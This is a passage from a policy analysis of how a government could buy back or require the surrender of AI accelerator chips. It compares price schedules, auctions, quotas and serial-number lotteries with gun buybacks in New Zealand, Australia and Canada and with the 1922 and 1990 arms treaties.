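A price schedule can avoid the worst results of a flat price by varying the payment with a chip's model, performance or condition. Boston's 2006 gun buyback got handguns by asking for them specifically, and a chip program could go further by setting a separate price for each model. It is hard to choose prices that match what owners want for their chips and to adjust them as the market changes.

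### A price for each unit of capacity

The simplest schedule pays per unit of computing capacity. The owner of the example fleet would give up an A100, which has 0.3 H100-equivalents, for $4,000, or about $13,300 per H100-equivalent. The same calculation gives $15,000 for an H100 and about $15,200 for a B200. At $15,500 per H100-equivalent, the owner would therefore surrender every working chip.

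| Chips in the example fleet | Number | Reservation value of each | Payment for each | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead chips | 100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A100 | 300 | $4,000 | $4,650 | $1.4 million |
| H100 | 400 | $15,000 | $15,500 | $6.2 million |
| B200 | 200 | $35,000 | $35,650 | $7.1 million |
| All | 1,000 | | | $14.7 million |

The flat price that collected the same chips cost $35 million. The owner's profit falls from $20.8 million to about $0.5 million.

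The result is this tidy because the example's reservation values are almost proportional to capacity, which real prices are not. At the resale prices Stoa listed in August, the B200 was the cheapest source of capacity and the A100 one of the most expensive. If the fleet's owner wanted those prices, a rate of $25,860 per H100-equivalent would bring in the B200s and H100s, which total 860 H100-equivalents, for $22.2 million. Adding the A100s would require raising the rate for every chip to about $31,600 and the bill to about $30 million, so the last 90 H100-equivalents would cost around $87,000 each. Paying the August resale price for each model would avoid this and collect the whole fleet for $22 million, slightly less than the single rate costs without the A100s.

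Paying by model wastes money on dead chips if nobody checks that the chips work. If the fleet's 100 dead chips are B200s and the authority pays by model without testing, they add about $3.6 million to the bill without removing any computing capacity. If a test costs $200, testing saves money once more than about 0.6% of B200s, or a little over 4% of A100s, are dead.

Evidence from cars suggests that a payment schedule based on a few visible features can come fairly close to owners' asking prices. *Fleet Turnover and Old Car Scrap Policies* (Alberini, Harrington and McConnell, 1998) used surveys from a Delaware vehicle retirement program and found that a car's mileage and condition predicted its owner's asking price well, and that the price fell steadily with age. But in Linn's data, a vehicle's age and class, which are easy to record, explained only about half the variation in odometer readings.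 He expects well-targeted payments to greatly reduce adverse selection but not eliminate it. A chip's closest equivalent to an odometer is its record of running hours and errors, which the owner usually holds.

Regulation can also lower the price owners will accept. In Alberini and colleagues' model, a driver who must pay for a repair to pass an emissions inspection subtracts the cost from what the car is worth to keep. Someone facing a $450 repair on a 1974 Dodge Dart may accept a $500 bounty. The model's simulations of a 1,000-car fleet found that a scrappage program alone was unlikely to cut emissions much, but that one combined with inspections might have benefits that exceed its cost. A rule that made owners fit monitoring equipment to every chip they kept would work the same way. If the equipment cost $1,000 per chip, a payment of about $14,800 per H100-equivalent would be enough to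 collect the example fleet.

### What to pay for

A program could pay for an accelerator's memory or the speed of its links to other chips instead of its arithmetic speed. The next table uses August's resale prices to show the payment at which an owner would give up each chip under different rules. It assumes that the A100 and H100 have 80 gigabytes of memory and the B200 has 180, and that their links to other chips in the same server carry 600, 900 and 1,800 gigabytes per second, respectively.

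| The program pays per | A100 | H100 | B200 | Order in which chips arrive as the price rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $9,490 | $25,860 | $43,860 | A100, H100, B200 |
| H100-equivalent | $31,600 | $25,860 | $19,100 | B200, H100, A100 |
| Gigabyte of memory | $119 | $323 | $244 | A100, B200, H100 |
| Gigabyte per second of link speed | $16 | $29 | $24 | A100, B200, H100 |

A program meant to cut total computing capacity should pay for arithmetic performance, which brings in the B200s first. If the concern is small groups running an already trained model, the program should pay for memory, which brings in the A100s. Owners paid for arithmetic performance will surrender their A100s last.

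Paying for link speed has limited value because fast links matter most in large training runs, which need thousands of chips. A single chip with fast links is of little concern. Nvidia sold the A100 and H100 both as modules with fast links and as plug-in cards with much slower ones, so a program that set prices by generation alone would overpay for the cards. The switches and cables that connect servers are separate equipment, so an owner who surrendered the chips but kept the network would have a head start on building another cluster.

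The authority could instead pay for a cluster in working order. Engineers would run a standard job across all the machines, record the serial numbers, pay according to the result and only then take the cluster apart. Dead chips would add nothing to the result, and chips with slow links would add less than healthy ones. But the result depends heavily on the job. Ornn's cost estimates for one openly available model, combined with an A100's rent of about half an H100's, imply that the two chips produce text at about the same speed. That is hard to believe, and the estimates are rough, but an owner paid by results would lobby for whichever job suited its hardware best. A cluster test would also be of little use for someone with a dozen A100s in an office, who may be one of the owners the authority most wants to reach.

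### Keeping up with the market

A schedule that matches owners' values when it is published can be badly wrong a few weeks later. According to Tunguz, an investor who follows chip prices, the B200's rent on Ornn's index rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later, and its premium over the H200 rose from $0.28 to $1.80. A B200 therefore rented for about 14% more than an H200 in March and about 57% more in April. An authority that had raised all its March prices by the same percentage would still have offered too little for B200s in April.

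The payments in the example fleet are only a little above the reservation values, so a small rise in chip values can make them too low. If chip values rise by 15% and the rate stays at $15,500, the owner still surrenders the A100s, which are now worth $4,600 against a payment of $4,650, but keeps the H100s and B200s. The share of the fleet's capacity that the program collects falls from 100% to 9.5%, the same as under the flat $6,000 offer.

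In a falling market, the authority overpays instead. If values drop by 35%, roughly what some Blackwell contracts lost in November, the authority pays $14.7 million for a fleet worth $9.2 million to its owner. A trader could buy B200s on the open market for $22,750 and hand them in for $35,650. High payments may also attract newly made or imported chips. Owners can also exploit a fixed schedule by renting out their chips while rents are high and surrendering them when rents fall.

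The authority could tie its payments to a published index. SemiAnalysis produces hourly indexes of rents for the A100, H100 and B200. Its H100 index fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, but the indexes are designed to be steady, so a sudden real change may take time to show up. The method rejects any single price that jumps implausibly far, and carries the last accepted price forward for a while when a source stops providing prices. It also gives more weight to the largest cloud companies, which own most of the chips, so their rental prices would help set what the government paid them. An average over several months would be harder to manipulate, but it would lag further behind the market.

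### Owners who would accept less

Even a perfectly up-to-date schedule overpays owners who would have accepted less. Economists call the excess an information rent because it comes from the buyer not knowing each seller's minimum price. Suppose a cloud company and a university each have 100 working H100s. The company would accept no less than $20,000 per chip and the university no less than $10,000, and the authority knows both figures but not which owner is which. If the authority pays $20,000 per chip, it can buy all 200, but the university receives a rent of $1 million.

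The authority can reduce the rent with a menu of two offers that leads each owner to pick the one intended for it:

- Surrender 100 chips for $1.5 million.
- Surrender 50 chips for $1 million.

The company would lose money on the larger deal and break even on the smaller one, so it takes the smaller. The university gains $500,000 from either, so an extra dollar on the larger deal is enough to make it choose that one.

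| Offer | Chips surrendered | Total cost | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per chip | 100 | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Menu of two deals | 150 | $2.5 million | about $16,700 |
| $20,000 per chip | 200 | $4 million | $20,000 |

The menu saves money by leaving 50 of the company's chips in use. Buying them would cost another $1.5 million, or $30,000 each, because raising the company's payment also raises the university's rent. A government that valued the removal of a chip at more than $30,000 should skip the menu and pay everyone $20,000. Menus also assume that the authority can tell when two sellers have the same owner. If the university split its chips between two companies and took the smaller deal twice, it would receive $2 million.

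A menu can sort chips by condition too. Suppose an owner can either accept $500 for an untested chip or pay $300 for a test and receive the full schedule price if the chip passes. The owner of a dead B200 takes the $500, so the fleet's 100 dead chips cost $50,000 instead of $3.6 million, and the authority tests only chips whose owners expect them to pass. The owner of a B200 that fails half the time would still pay for the test, so the test would have to run long enough to catch intermittent faults.

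#### Reverse auctions

In a reverse auction, sellers bid the price they would accept, and the buyer takes the lowest bids. The bids reflect current market prices, so the buyer doesn't need to publish a price schedule. Suppose four owners have 1,000 H100-equivalents each and want $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 and $20,000 per unit. An authority that wants 2,000 units buys from the first two and pays both the lowest rejected bid, $16,000 per unit, for a total of $32 million. Neither winner's own bid sets the price it receives, so neither has a reason to bid more than it would accept.

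If the authority wants all 4,000 units, it rejects no bids, so the last owner can ask for any price. For this reason, Ausubel and Cramton's plan for mortgage securities had the Treasury buy only about half of each security. A program to remove most of the world's capacity would have little competition to rely on, because five companies hold most of it. Large bidders can also raise the price by offering only some of their chips. Auctions would work better for the hundreds of smaller cloud companies, universities and businesses that own chips, as long as the authority sought only some of their chips.

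An auction still needs a rule for comparing different chips. At August's prices, the authority would mostly buy B200s if it ranked bids by price per H100-equivalent, and A100s if it ranked them by price per chip.

### Letting owners set their own price

Self-assessment gives owners a reason to report their chips' value honestly. The economist Arnold Harberger proposed in the 1960s that property owners should declare what their property was worth, pay tax on that amount and sell to anyone who offered it. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl argued for applying the idea to most kinds of property. In a chip program, each owner would name a price for each chip, pay a yearly fee based on that price, and have to sell the chip to the authority at that price on request.

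Suppose the fee is 10% of the stated price, and the owner of a B200 worth $35,000 thinks there is a 10% chance that the authority will buy it this year. Adding $1,000 to the price costs $100 in fees and brings in an extra $100 on average from a possible sale. But the authority buys cheaper chips first, so a higher price also makes a sale less likely, and the owner loses money by exaggerating. Understating the value by $1,000 saves $100 in fees but raises the chance of having to sell for less than the chip is worth. The owner therefore does best by stating $35,000.

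Self-assessment works only if the fee rate roughly equals the chance of a sale. If the authority intends to buy every chip, a sale is almost certain, so an owner who raises the declared price by $1,000 pays $100 more in fees and receives $1,000 more from the sale. The authority would have to refuse prices above a ceiling, which amounts to returning to a schedule. Self-assessment therefore suits a program that buys a small share of the chips each year.

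The fee cannot reach undeclared chips. An owner who never lists a B200 pays no fee and receives no demand to sell it, and hiding 1,000 of them would save $3.5 million a year. The fee would push some owners to hide chips they might otherwise have declared. It is also compulsory, so a purely voluntary program could not charge it.

### Bonuses for a whole fleet

An authority can prevent owners from surrendering only their worst chips by paying for an owner's whole fleet or nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 chips whose condition only the owner knew, collecting every chip cost $20 million, twice what they were worth. With a single offer for the whole fleet, anything over $10 million is enough. The authority needs to know only the chips' average condition, which it can estimate by testing a random sample.

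Adding a bonus for completeness to a schedule works similarly. At $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the example fleet's owner surrenders the A100s and H100s but keeps the 200 B200s, because each would bring in $500 less than it is worth. A bonus of just over $100,000 for surrendering the whole fleet covers that shortfall. The program then pays about $14.4 million in total, about $375,000 less than if it paid $15,500 per H100-equivalent.

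Owners might also accept less per chip for an entire site than for half of one, because emptying the site lets them end its lease and power contract. A cloud company that has promised its chips to customers under multi-year contracts would want more, to cover the cost of breaking those contracts.

If the program paid the same bonus for every emptied site, an owner could spread one cluster over 20 small sites and collect 20 bonuses. The bonus should therefore depend on the capacity surrendered and cover only clusters that existed before the announcement. An owner could also move its 200 best chips to a subsidiary and then offer the rest as its whole fleet. Checking for this requires a reliable record of the chips the owner originally had.

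### New Zealand's price list

New Zealand's gun buyback used one of the most detailed price schedules that any surrender program has published. On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms within a month, and owners had from June 20 to December 20 to comply. They could hand in a banned gun for payment, have a gunsmith modify it with a subsidy of up to NZ$300, or apply to keep it for a purpose such as pest control. Anyone who did none of these would be breaking the law. Unlike American buybacks, the scheme was compulsory and paid by model.

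The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) describes how the police set the prices. The accounting firm KPMG worked out a base price for each make and model from retailers' prices, online sales and specialists' valuations just before March 2019. According to RNZ's *Banned weapons*, the base price was the gun's value minus the seller's profit margin. Owners received 95% of it for a gun in new or near-new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition, which included guns that didn't work. The New Zealand Gazette's *Prohibited Firearms Buy-Back Price List* (2019) includes these prices, in New Zealand dollars:

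| Gun | Base price | New or near new | Used | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese SKS | $750 | $713 | $525 | $188 |
| ATI AR-15 | $1,500 | $1,425 | $1,050 | $375 |
| Colt AR-15 | $3,500 | $3,325 | $2,450 | $875 |
| Heckler & Koch 94 | $10,000 | $9,500 | $7,000 | $2,500 |

The payment for a broken Heckler & Koch 94 was higher than for a near-new ATI rifle. If a chip program used the same 25% rate, it would pay about $8,900 for a dead B200 in the example fleet, nearly twice as much as for a working A100. Such payments may be acceptable for guns, which a gunsmith might repair, but a chip program would be spending a lot on dead chips.

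Because the ban stopped people from legally trading the guns as before, the police did not have to deal with market prices rising above the list. Accelerator prices could rise above such a list if governments stopped production but let owners keep using and selling their chips.

The list still needed corrections, and it grew from 314 guns to 454 as owners turned up with models that the police hadn't known about. The police increased the payments for 273 items after owners had handed them in, 98 of them because of additions or corrections to the list. KPMG had also considered the risk that owners would take guns apart, since the pieces could sometimes be worth more than the whole. On the Gazette's list, a used ATI AR-15 earned $1,050, while a barrel assembly, bolt, trigger, grip, buffer tube and stock in the same condition would have earned $1,330 if the police had accepted them separately.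 A chip program that listed prices for servers, boards and memory would have to check that a server's parts didn't add up to more than the price of the whole server.

Paying different owners different prices also caused problems. Dealers could claim only the wholesale cost of their stock but nearly the retail value of their own guns, so they had a reason to describe stock as personal property. The police meant to stop dealers from claiming at public collection events, but the block failed at first, and about 20% of dealers handed in personal items there before the police fixed it. The police later said they accepted the dealers' word.

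One option worked like the menus described above. An owner who thought a gun was rare, or that modifications had made it worth at least 30% more than the list price, could pay a non-refundable NZ$138 for a panel to value it individually. The fee was small compared with the possible gain on an expensive rifle, but high enough to deter the owner of an ordinary one.

#### What the scheme collected

By February 13, 2020, owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns. Of those handed in by December 21, 58% were in new or near-new condition and only 2% were in poor condition, whereas 23% of the guns in the Sacramento survey were broken. A graded schedule should produce this contrast, but the ban probably explains much of it, since owners could not lawfully keep their good guns and hand in the bad ones. Some grades may also be inflated, because assessors graded guns in front of their owners and moving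 a gun from "used" to "near new" raised the payment by more than a third.

Some people handed in guns for reasons other than payment. People without a valid license received nothing but were protected from prosecution, and 8.7% of the guns came in under this kind of amnesty. A similar amnesty might persuade some owners of illegal chips, although the gun owners also faced a new ban and a deadline.

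The Auditor-General's office concluded that the police had run the scheme well. It found no evidence that any gun had gone missing between collection and destruction. Of the owners surveyed at collection events, 78% thought their payment was fair. The office also found that the process for disputing a valuation was unclear, and that a contractor's unauthorized software update had exposed owners' details, which a dealer then viewed. Companies that treat the size of their clusters as a trade secret would worry about a similar leak from a chip surrender program.

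The police expected compensation to reach about NZ$120 million, within the NZ$150 million budget. Administration would cost up to NZ$35 million, almost double the original estimate and about NZ$570 per gun. A second buyback in 2021 covered types of gun that the first had left out. It collected 1,078 guns, about half as many as the police had expected, and cost NZ$6.2 million, of which only NZ$2.4 million went to owners (RNZ, 2021). Overheads were roughly NZ$3,500 per gun, much higher than in the first buyback. This suggests that a program for small, scattered holders of chips could spend a lot on staff and testing for each chip it collected.

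#### How many guns there were

Official totals differ slightly. According to TheLawyerMag, a minister later reported 60,297 guns collected and 5,630 modified in the first buyback, along with 299,837 parts and magazines. *Estimation of Civilian-Held Firearms in New Zealand* (Okur, 2025) uses a police figure of 61,441 guns collected and destroyed between 2019 and 2021. The totals nearly match if the police figure covers both buybacks, since adding the 1,078 guns from 2021 to the minister's total gives 61,375.

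The number of banned guns that owners originally had is far less certain. Police estimates ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000, so the 61,332 guns could be nearly all of them or only a quarter. The police had guessed that the ban covered 5% to 20% of a rough total for all guns. An economic research institute that reviewed the estimates had little confidence in them, partly because owners could turn a legal gun into a banned one by changing a few parts. The Auditor-General's office therefore couldn't say whether the scheme had been worth the money.

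The police did much better at accounting for military-style semi-automatics, which had required a special permit before the ban. Their records listed 15,037 of these guns. By February 2020, owners had handed in 10,009 and had claims or applications in progress for another 4,211, together about 95% of the total. The police could check surrenders against this list, although it had errors and some owners said the police had asked them for guns they had already surrendered.

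The police said in a follow-up report, the Office of the Auditor-General's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty*, that they had done no further work on a better estimate for the rest and were instead building a registry of all legally held guns. The registry opened in June 2023, and three years later it contained 683,435 guns belonging to 63% of license holders, according to New Zealand Police (2026). At that rate it will hold about 1.1 million by the 2028 deadline. Okur, working from import records, estimates that civilians hold nearly 1.6 million lawfully imported guns.

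## Requiring a share of each owner's chips

A quota requires every owner to surrender a set share of its chips, but owners may still be able to choose which ones. If they can, they will hand in the chips they value least. The government might pay for the chips, and in the United States it would have to, but which chips it receives depends on how the rules define the share, not on the payment.

### Four ways to define 30%

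The table shows what the owner of the example fleet would surrender under four versions of a 30% quota. In the last version, the authority picks the chips by lottery.

| Quota | Chips surrendered | H100-equivalents removed | Share of capacity | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of all chips | 100 dead chips, 200 A100s | 60 | 6.3% | $0.8 million |
| 30% of capacity | 300 A100s, 195 H100s | 285 | 30% | $4.1 million |
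| 30% of the working chips of each model | 90 A100s, 120 H100s, 60 B200s | 285 | 30% | $4.3 million |
| 30% of all chips, picked at random (average result) | 30 dead chips, 90 A100s, 120 H100s, 60 B200s | 285 | 30% | $4.3 million |

A quota by count does little better than the flat $6,000 offer. The owner could keep its A100s by buying chips beyond repair and surrendering those instead. At $500 each, 200 of them would cost $100,000 and let the owner keep A100s worth $800,000. Repeating the quota helps. If the owner had to surrender 30% of its remaining chips every year and bought no others, it would run out of dead chips in the first year and A100s in the second. After three years it would have surrendered 66% of its chips but only 37% of its capacity.

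Dead chips don't count toward a quota based on capacity. The owner starts with the A100s because, at the example's reservation values, they cost it the least per H100-equivalent. At August's resale prices, the B200 is the cheapest per H100-equivalent, so the owner would instead surrender 124 B200s and keep everything else. The authority removes 30% of the computing capacity either way, but the first set of chips contains 43% of the working fleet's memory and the second only 24%. The difference in memory matters if the authority is worried about small groups running finished models.

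A quota for each generation gets some of the newest chips, provided that only working ones count. Suppose the 100 dead chips were B200s and the rules accepted them. The owner would have 300 B200s, including the dead ones, and could meet its quota of 90 with dead chips alone. The program would then remove only 15.5% of the fleet's capacity. Even if dead chips didn't count, the owner would surrender the worst chips of each model, such as those with intermittent faults.

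Random selection also prevents owners from choosing to surrender chips with hidden faults. The result is fairly predictable for a fleet of this size, with about 95% of draws removing between 28% and 32% of the capacity. Results vary more for small owners. If an owner with seven A100s and three B200s must give up three chips, it has a 29% chance of keeping all its B200s and a one in 120 chance of losing all three, which make up more than three-quarters of its capacity. These differences would largely even out across thousands of owners, but the unlucky ones would complain.

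### Picking chips by serial number

No authority has drawn lots for chips, but there is a detailed proposal for something close to it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest random return requests as a way to check that exported chips have not been smuggled to another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, would run the procedure:

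1. BIS sets up a registry of chip serial numbers and their owners.
2. BIS or an accredited auditor draws serial numbers at random.
3. The owners ship those chips, by an established carrier, to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours.
4. Staff there check the chips against the records and send them back.

The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. A late or missing chip, or signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or a visit. Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to be highly effective and not much of a burden. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which engineers replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of failures, and suggest that BIS could lend owners spare chips while theirs were away.

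A surrender program could use the same registry and lottery, but it would take the chips for good and in far larger numbers. At the replacement rate in that study, the example fleet's engineers would swap four or five chips a year, while a 30% quota would take 300. An owner can't pull that many out of service in two days without breaking promises to customers, so the authority would have to allow weeks or months.

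Accelerators usually sit in servers of eight. If the authority drew 30% of chips individually at random, only about 6% of full servers would keep all eight, and the owner would have to rebuild the rest from the remaining chips. Drawing whole servers would avoid this but make results more uneven for small owners.

Owners also have a much stronger incentive to cheat when the authority keeps the chip, because any owner can save up to $35,000 by putting a B200's serial number on a dead one. An owner whose chip will be returned gains nothing by sending a different one, unless the real chip has gone missing. Avellar and Grunewald warn about swapped serial numbers and replicas even in their milder version. They also describe an indictment this year alleging that smugglers staged dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. As a better check, the authority could switch the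 chip on and verify its identity using the cryptographic key that modern accelerators carry, once when it draws the chip and again when the chip arrives.

The program would also need a rule for chips that the owner says it has lost or scrapped. If the program replaced them with chips drawn at random, an owner who falsely reported a B200 as scrapped would save $20,800 on average, because the average chip in the example fleet is worth $14,200 to its owner. The replacement should be at least as good as the missing chip, or the fine should exceed the missing chip's value.

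Return requests might still be a cheap way to test the registry before a quota takes effect. If an owner had secretly moved 100 of its 1,000 registered chips, a request for 30 randomly chosen chips would include at least one of the missing ones about 96% of the time. Neither a return request nor a quota covers chips that were never registered.

### What two arms treaties let countries keep

Governments have faced the same question about warships and tanks, and they answered it in opposite ways.

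The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed by name the 70 battleships and battlecruisers that the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy could keep. The British Empire kept 22, the United States 18 and the others ten each. They had to scrap or disarm the rest, apart from a few hulls that they could convert to other uses, and stop building new ones for ten years, with limited exceptions. The treaty also capped the total weight of replacement ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

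Because the list was fixed, no navy could later hand in a worse ship than the one it had promised. The countries instead argued at the conference over which ships to give up. The American opening proposal would have scrapped the *Mutsu*, a powerful new Japanese battleship. Japan refused and offered the older *Settsu* instead. To keep the balance, the treaty let the United States complete two more battleships and Britain build two new ones, in exchange for scrapping older ships. The navies then put their effort into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number.

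Listing ships by name was practical because there were only 70 and everybody could see them. Listing millions of accelerators would require a reliable registry, though a treaty could name data centers instead. As with the cruisers, owners would then have a reason to invest in whatever the list left out, such as smaller sites.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set ceilings and left the choice to each country. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could each have the following between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains:

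| Category | Limit for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

A 1950s tank counted the same as a new one, so countries destroyed their oldest equipment. NATO organized this across borders, with members such as the United States and Germany passing spare tanks to allies such as Turkey and Greece, which destroyed even older models. The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by the end of 1995.

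Getting rid of old tanks still served the treaty's main purpose. The Warsaw Pact had far more tanks and artillery in Europe than NATO, and NATO feared a surprise attack that relied on those numbers. A chip treaty with equally broad categories would work less well, because chip generations differ so much. If a generation quota grouped the H100 and B200 as "recent chips", the example fleet's owner would meet it by surrendering 90 A100s and 180 H100s, losing 22% of its capacity instead of 30% and keeping every B200.

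Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. It later promised to destroy or convert about 14,500 pieces there. Chips are much easier to move than tanks, so the authority would want to set the date for counting them before it announced a quota.

The 1990 treaty's limit on what countries could keep is worth copying. A quota only specifies what owners must give up. An owner under a ceiling on total capacity gains nothing by buying dead chips to hand in, and can't surrender 30% of its fleet and then buy that capacity back. However, the authority has to inspect the chips that owners keep, which it can avoid under a simple quota.

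### Who obeyed compulsory gun programs

A quota works only if owners comply. The best evidence on compliance comes from countries that banned certain guns and paid owners to hand them in. New Zealand did this, but nobody knows what share of the banned guns owners gave up. Australia and Canada have also tried this, and both have started new programs since 2024.

#### Australia

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia banned several types of rifles and shotguns. Owners had 12 months to surrender them for payment, and keeping one after that was a serious crime (Peters 2013, *Rational Firearm Regulation*). The government also bought dealers' stocks. It put the total at 642,000 long guns in an answer to a senator's question published by the Parliament of Australia.

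Nobody knows what share that was. New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania had not required owners to register many types of long gun, so officially there are no reliable figures for how many guns were eligible. A summary in NCJRS, the US Justice Department's library of criminal justice research, gives estimates of 40% to 80%, which would mean owners had about 800,000 to 1.6 million banned guns to begin with.

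According to the same summary, Australia collected mostly low-risk weapons, the opposite of what American buybacks aim for. The government, rather than the owners, caused that selection by banning types that criminals didn't typically use.

Australia's newest gun buyback is closer to a quota by count. After two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Sydney's Bondi Beach in December 2025, New South Wales passed a law limiting most recreational hunters to four guns each. Farmers may have ten, and sport shooters ten or more with police approval. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*, the new limits and a reclassification of some gun types affect about 50,000 license holders and up to 274,000 guns, 24% of those registered in the state.

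An owner over the limit chooses which guns to give up. New South Wales pays a fixed price for each type, from A$450 for an air rifle to A$1,000 for a revolver or a centerfire rifle, according to the NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW*. An opposition politician described a farmer who had paid A$2,900 for a gun and would get A$850 for it (Spina-Matthews, 2026, *NSW gun buyback could leave gun owners thousands out of pocket*). The state's premier replied that the government was paying more than the recommended retail price for many other types. If both statements are true, owners have a strong reason to surrender cheap guns and keep expensive ones.

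The state plans to let owners of guns worth at least A$3,000 pay for a valuation from early 2027, with payments of up to A$10,000. It has told them not to use the standard route in the meantime. Guns handed in this year will therefore probably be worth less than those handed in later. Collectors and dealers have no limit, so someone with a valuable collection has a reason to apply for a different license.

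In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together, these guns make up 4% of the 274,000. The applications covered about four guns each, so many applicants probably had large collections. It is too early to judge compliance because the buyback is due to run for a year, the ownership limits have not yet taken effect, and only six police stations were due to accept guns in November (The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026)).

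#### Canada

Canada banned many models of "assault-style" firearms in 2020 and added more in 2024 and 2025. Owners could apply for compensation, deactivate their guns at their own expense, export them, or give them to the police without payment. Taking part in the compensation program is voluntary, but owners must comply with the law (Government of Canada, *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing*, 2026).

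By the March 31 deadline, 37,869 people had declared more than 67,000 guns. That was about half of the 136,000 the government had planned to buy, according to PolySeSouvient's *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026). PolySeSouvient, which campaigns for stricter gun control, blames the low figure partly on misinformation from the gun lobby.

About 8,600 of the declared guns, roughly one in eight, may stay with their owners because they are in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where provincial laws have kept the program from operating. Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026), citing government records, reported in October that owners had surrendered 41% of the banned guns, or about 56,000 if that is a share of the same 136,000. PolySeSouvient said in November that the government still had not published a final count.

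Businesses handed in over 12,000 guns in 2024 and 2025 and claimed compensation for more than 61,900 in a later round that closed in June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). Together that is more than individuals declared. Shops can't sell banned rifles to ordinary customers, so compensation may be their best chance of getting their money back. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many banned guns businesses had, so their compliance rate is unknown.

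Canada's gun amnesty was due to end on October 30, 2026. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, the government extended the amnesty until 90 days after the ruling, which it expects in 2027, so owners who declared nothing still face no penalty. The ban also leaves out the SKS, a semi-automatic rifle that PolySeSouvient says is the model most used in recent mass shootings and killings of police officers, so even full compliance would have left those rifles in circulation.

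#### What this suggests for chips

None of these programs has published a comparison of the guns people surrendered with the ones they kept illegally. But the figures suggest that banning guns and paying owners to surrender them can leave a large share in private hands when the government doesn't know who owns them.

Uneven compliance may not matter much for a program meant to cut total computing capacity. Companies that Epoch AI can identify by name hold about 78% of the world's capacity. If they all met a 30% quota and the owners of only half the remaining capacity did, the program would still remove about 27% of the total. If the program were aimed at unmonitored chips, though, the owners who ignored the quota would be the ones it was meant to reach.

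Canadian businesses are a more encouraging comparison than Canadian households, since most chips belong to companies. But those businesses had lost the right to sell their stock, while a chip owner under a quota would be giving up equipment that earns money.

### Quotas for countries

A treaty could set a quota for each country and let the government, rather than the chips' owners, decide which chips to give up. If one company held 60% of a country's capacity, the government could meet a 30% quota with chips from universities and small cloud companies and leave that company's largest training cluster untouched. A treaty meant to limit training would also need a limit on each large cluster.

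The treaty would also have to specify which country's quota a chip counts toward, because American cloud companies run data centers around the world. If a chip counts toward the country it is in, other governments would have to seize American property to meet their quotas, and owners could move chips to countries with lower quotas. If it counts toward its owner's home country, the US government would need other governments' help to collect American-owned chips abroad.

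Requiring every owner to surrender the same percentage of its chips would preserve the current ratios between owners. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had about 14.3 million H100-equivalents and Chinese customers had 1.1 million. A 30% cut would leave them with about 10 million and 0.8 million, and the ratio would still be nearly 13 to 1. China might refuse to make that ratio permanent. In 1922, Japan accepted a naval limit of three-fifths of the tonnage allowed to either the United States or Britain. It came to resent the limit and gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty.

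Adverse selection can return if countries are free to stay out of a chip treaty. A country with few chips, or one that doesn't plan to build advanced AI, loses little by joining, while the countries whose chips matter most have the most to lose. Almost every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all built nuclear weapons, never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. High compliance among members can therefore be misleading. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the countries would have done anyway. Every member of a chip treaty could meet its quota while the world's largest clusters kept growing.

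Participation can be partial even within one country, as Australia's new gun buyback shows. In 1996 the federal and state governments agreed unanimously, as Reuter and Mouzos note. This time, plans for a nationwide program stalled over who would pay and how to run it, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Only New South Wales, where the attack happened, and the Australian Capital Territory have joined. If New South Wales collected all 274,000 affected guns, that would be less than 7% of the 4.1 million legally owned in Australia. A New South Wales owner with a valuable rifle might also get more by selling it to a licensed buyer in Queensland than by surrendering it for A$1,000.

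A partial AI agreement might not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect most other countries to follow if those two lead, and suggest offering members security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions if these aren't enough. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to deal with a few countries that refuse to let others track their chips. But tracking could become infeasible if those countries had enough untracked chips.

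Payment alone would be a poor way to attract member countries. If an international fund offered every country the same price per H100-equivalent, the offer would appeal most to countries with idle data centers and least to those racing to build better AI. A voluntary program for chip owners has the same problem.

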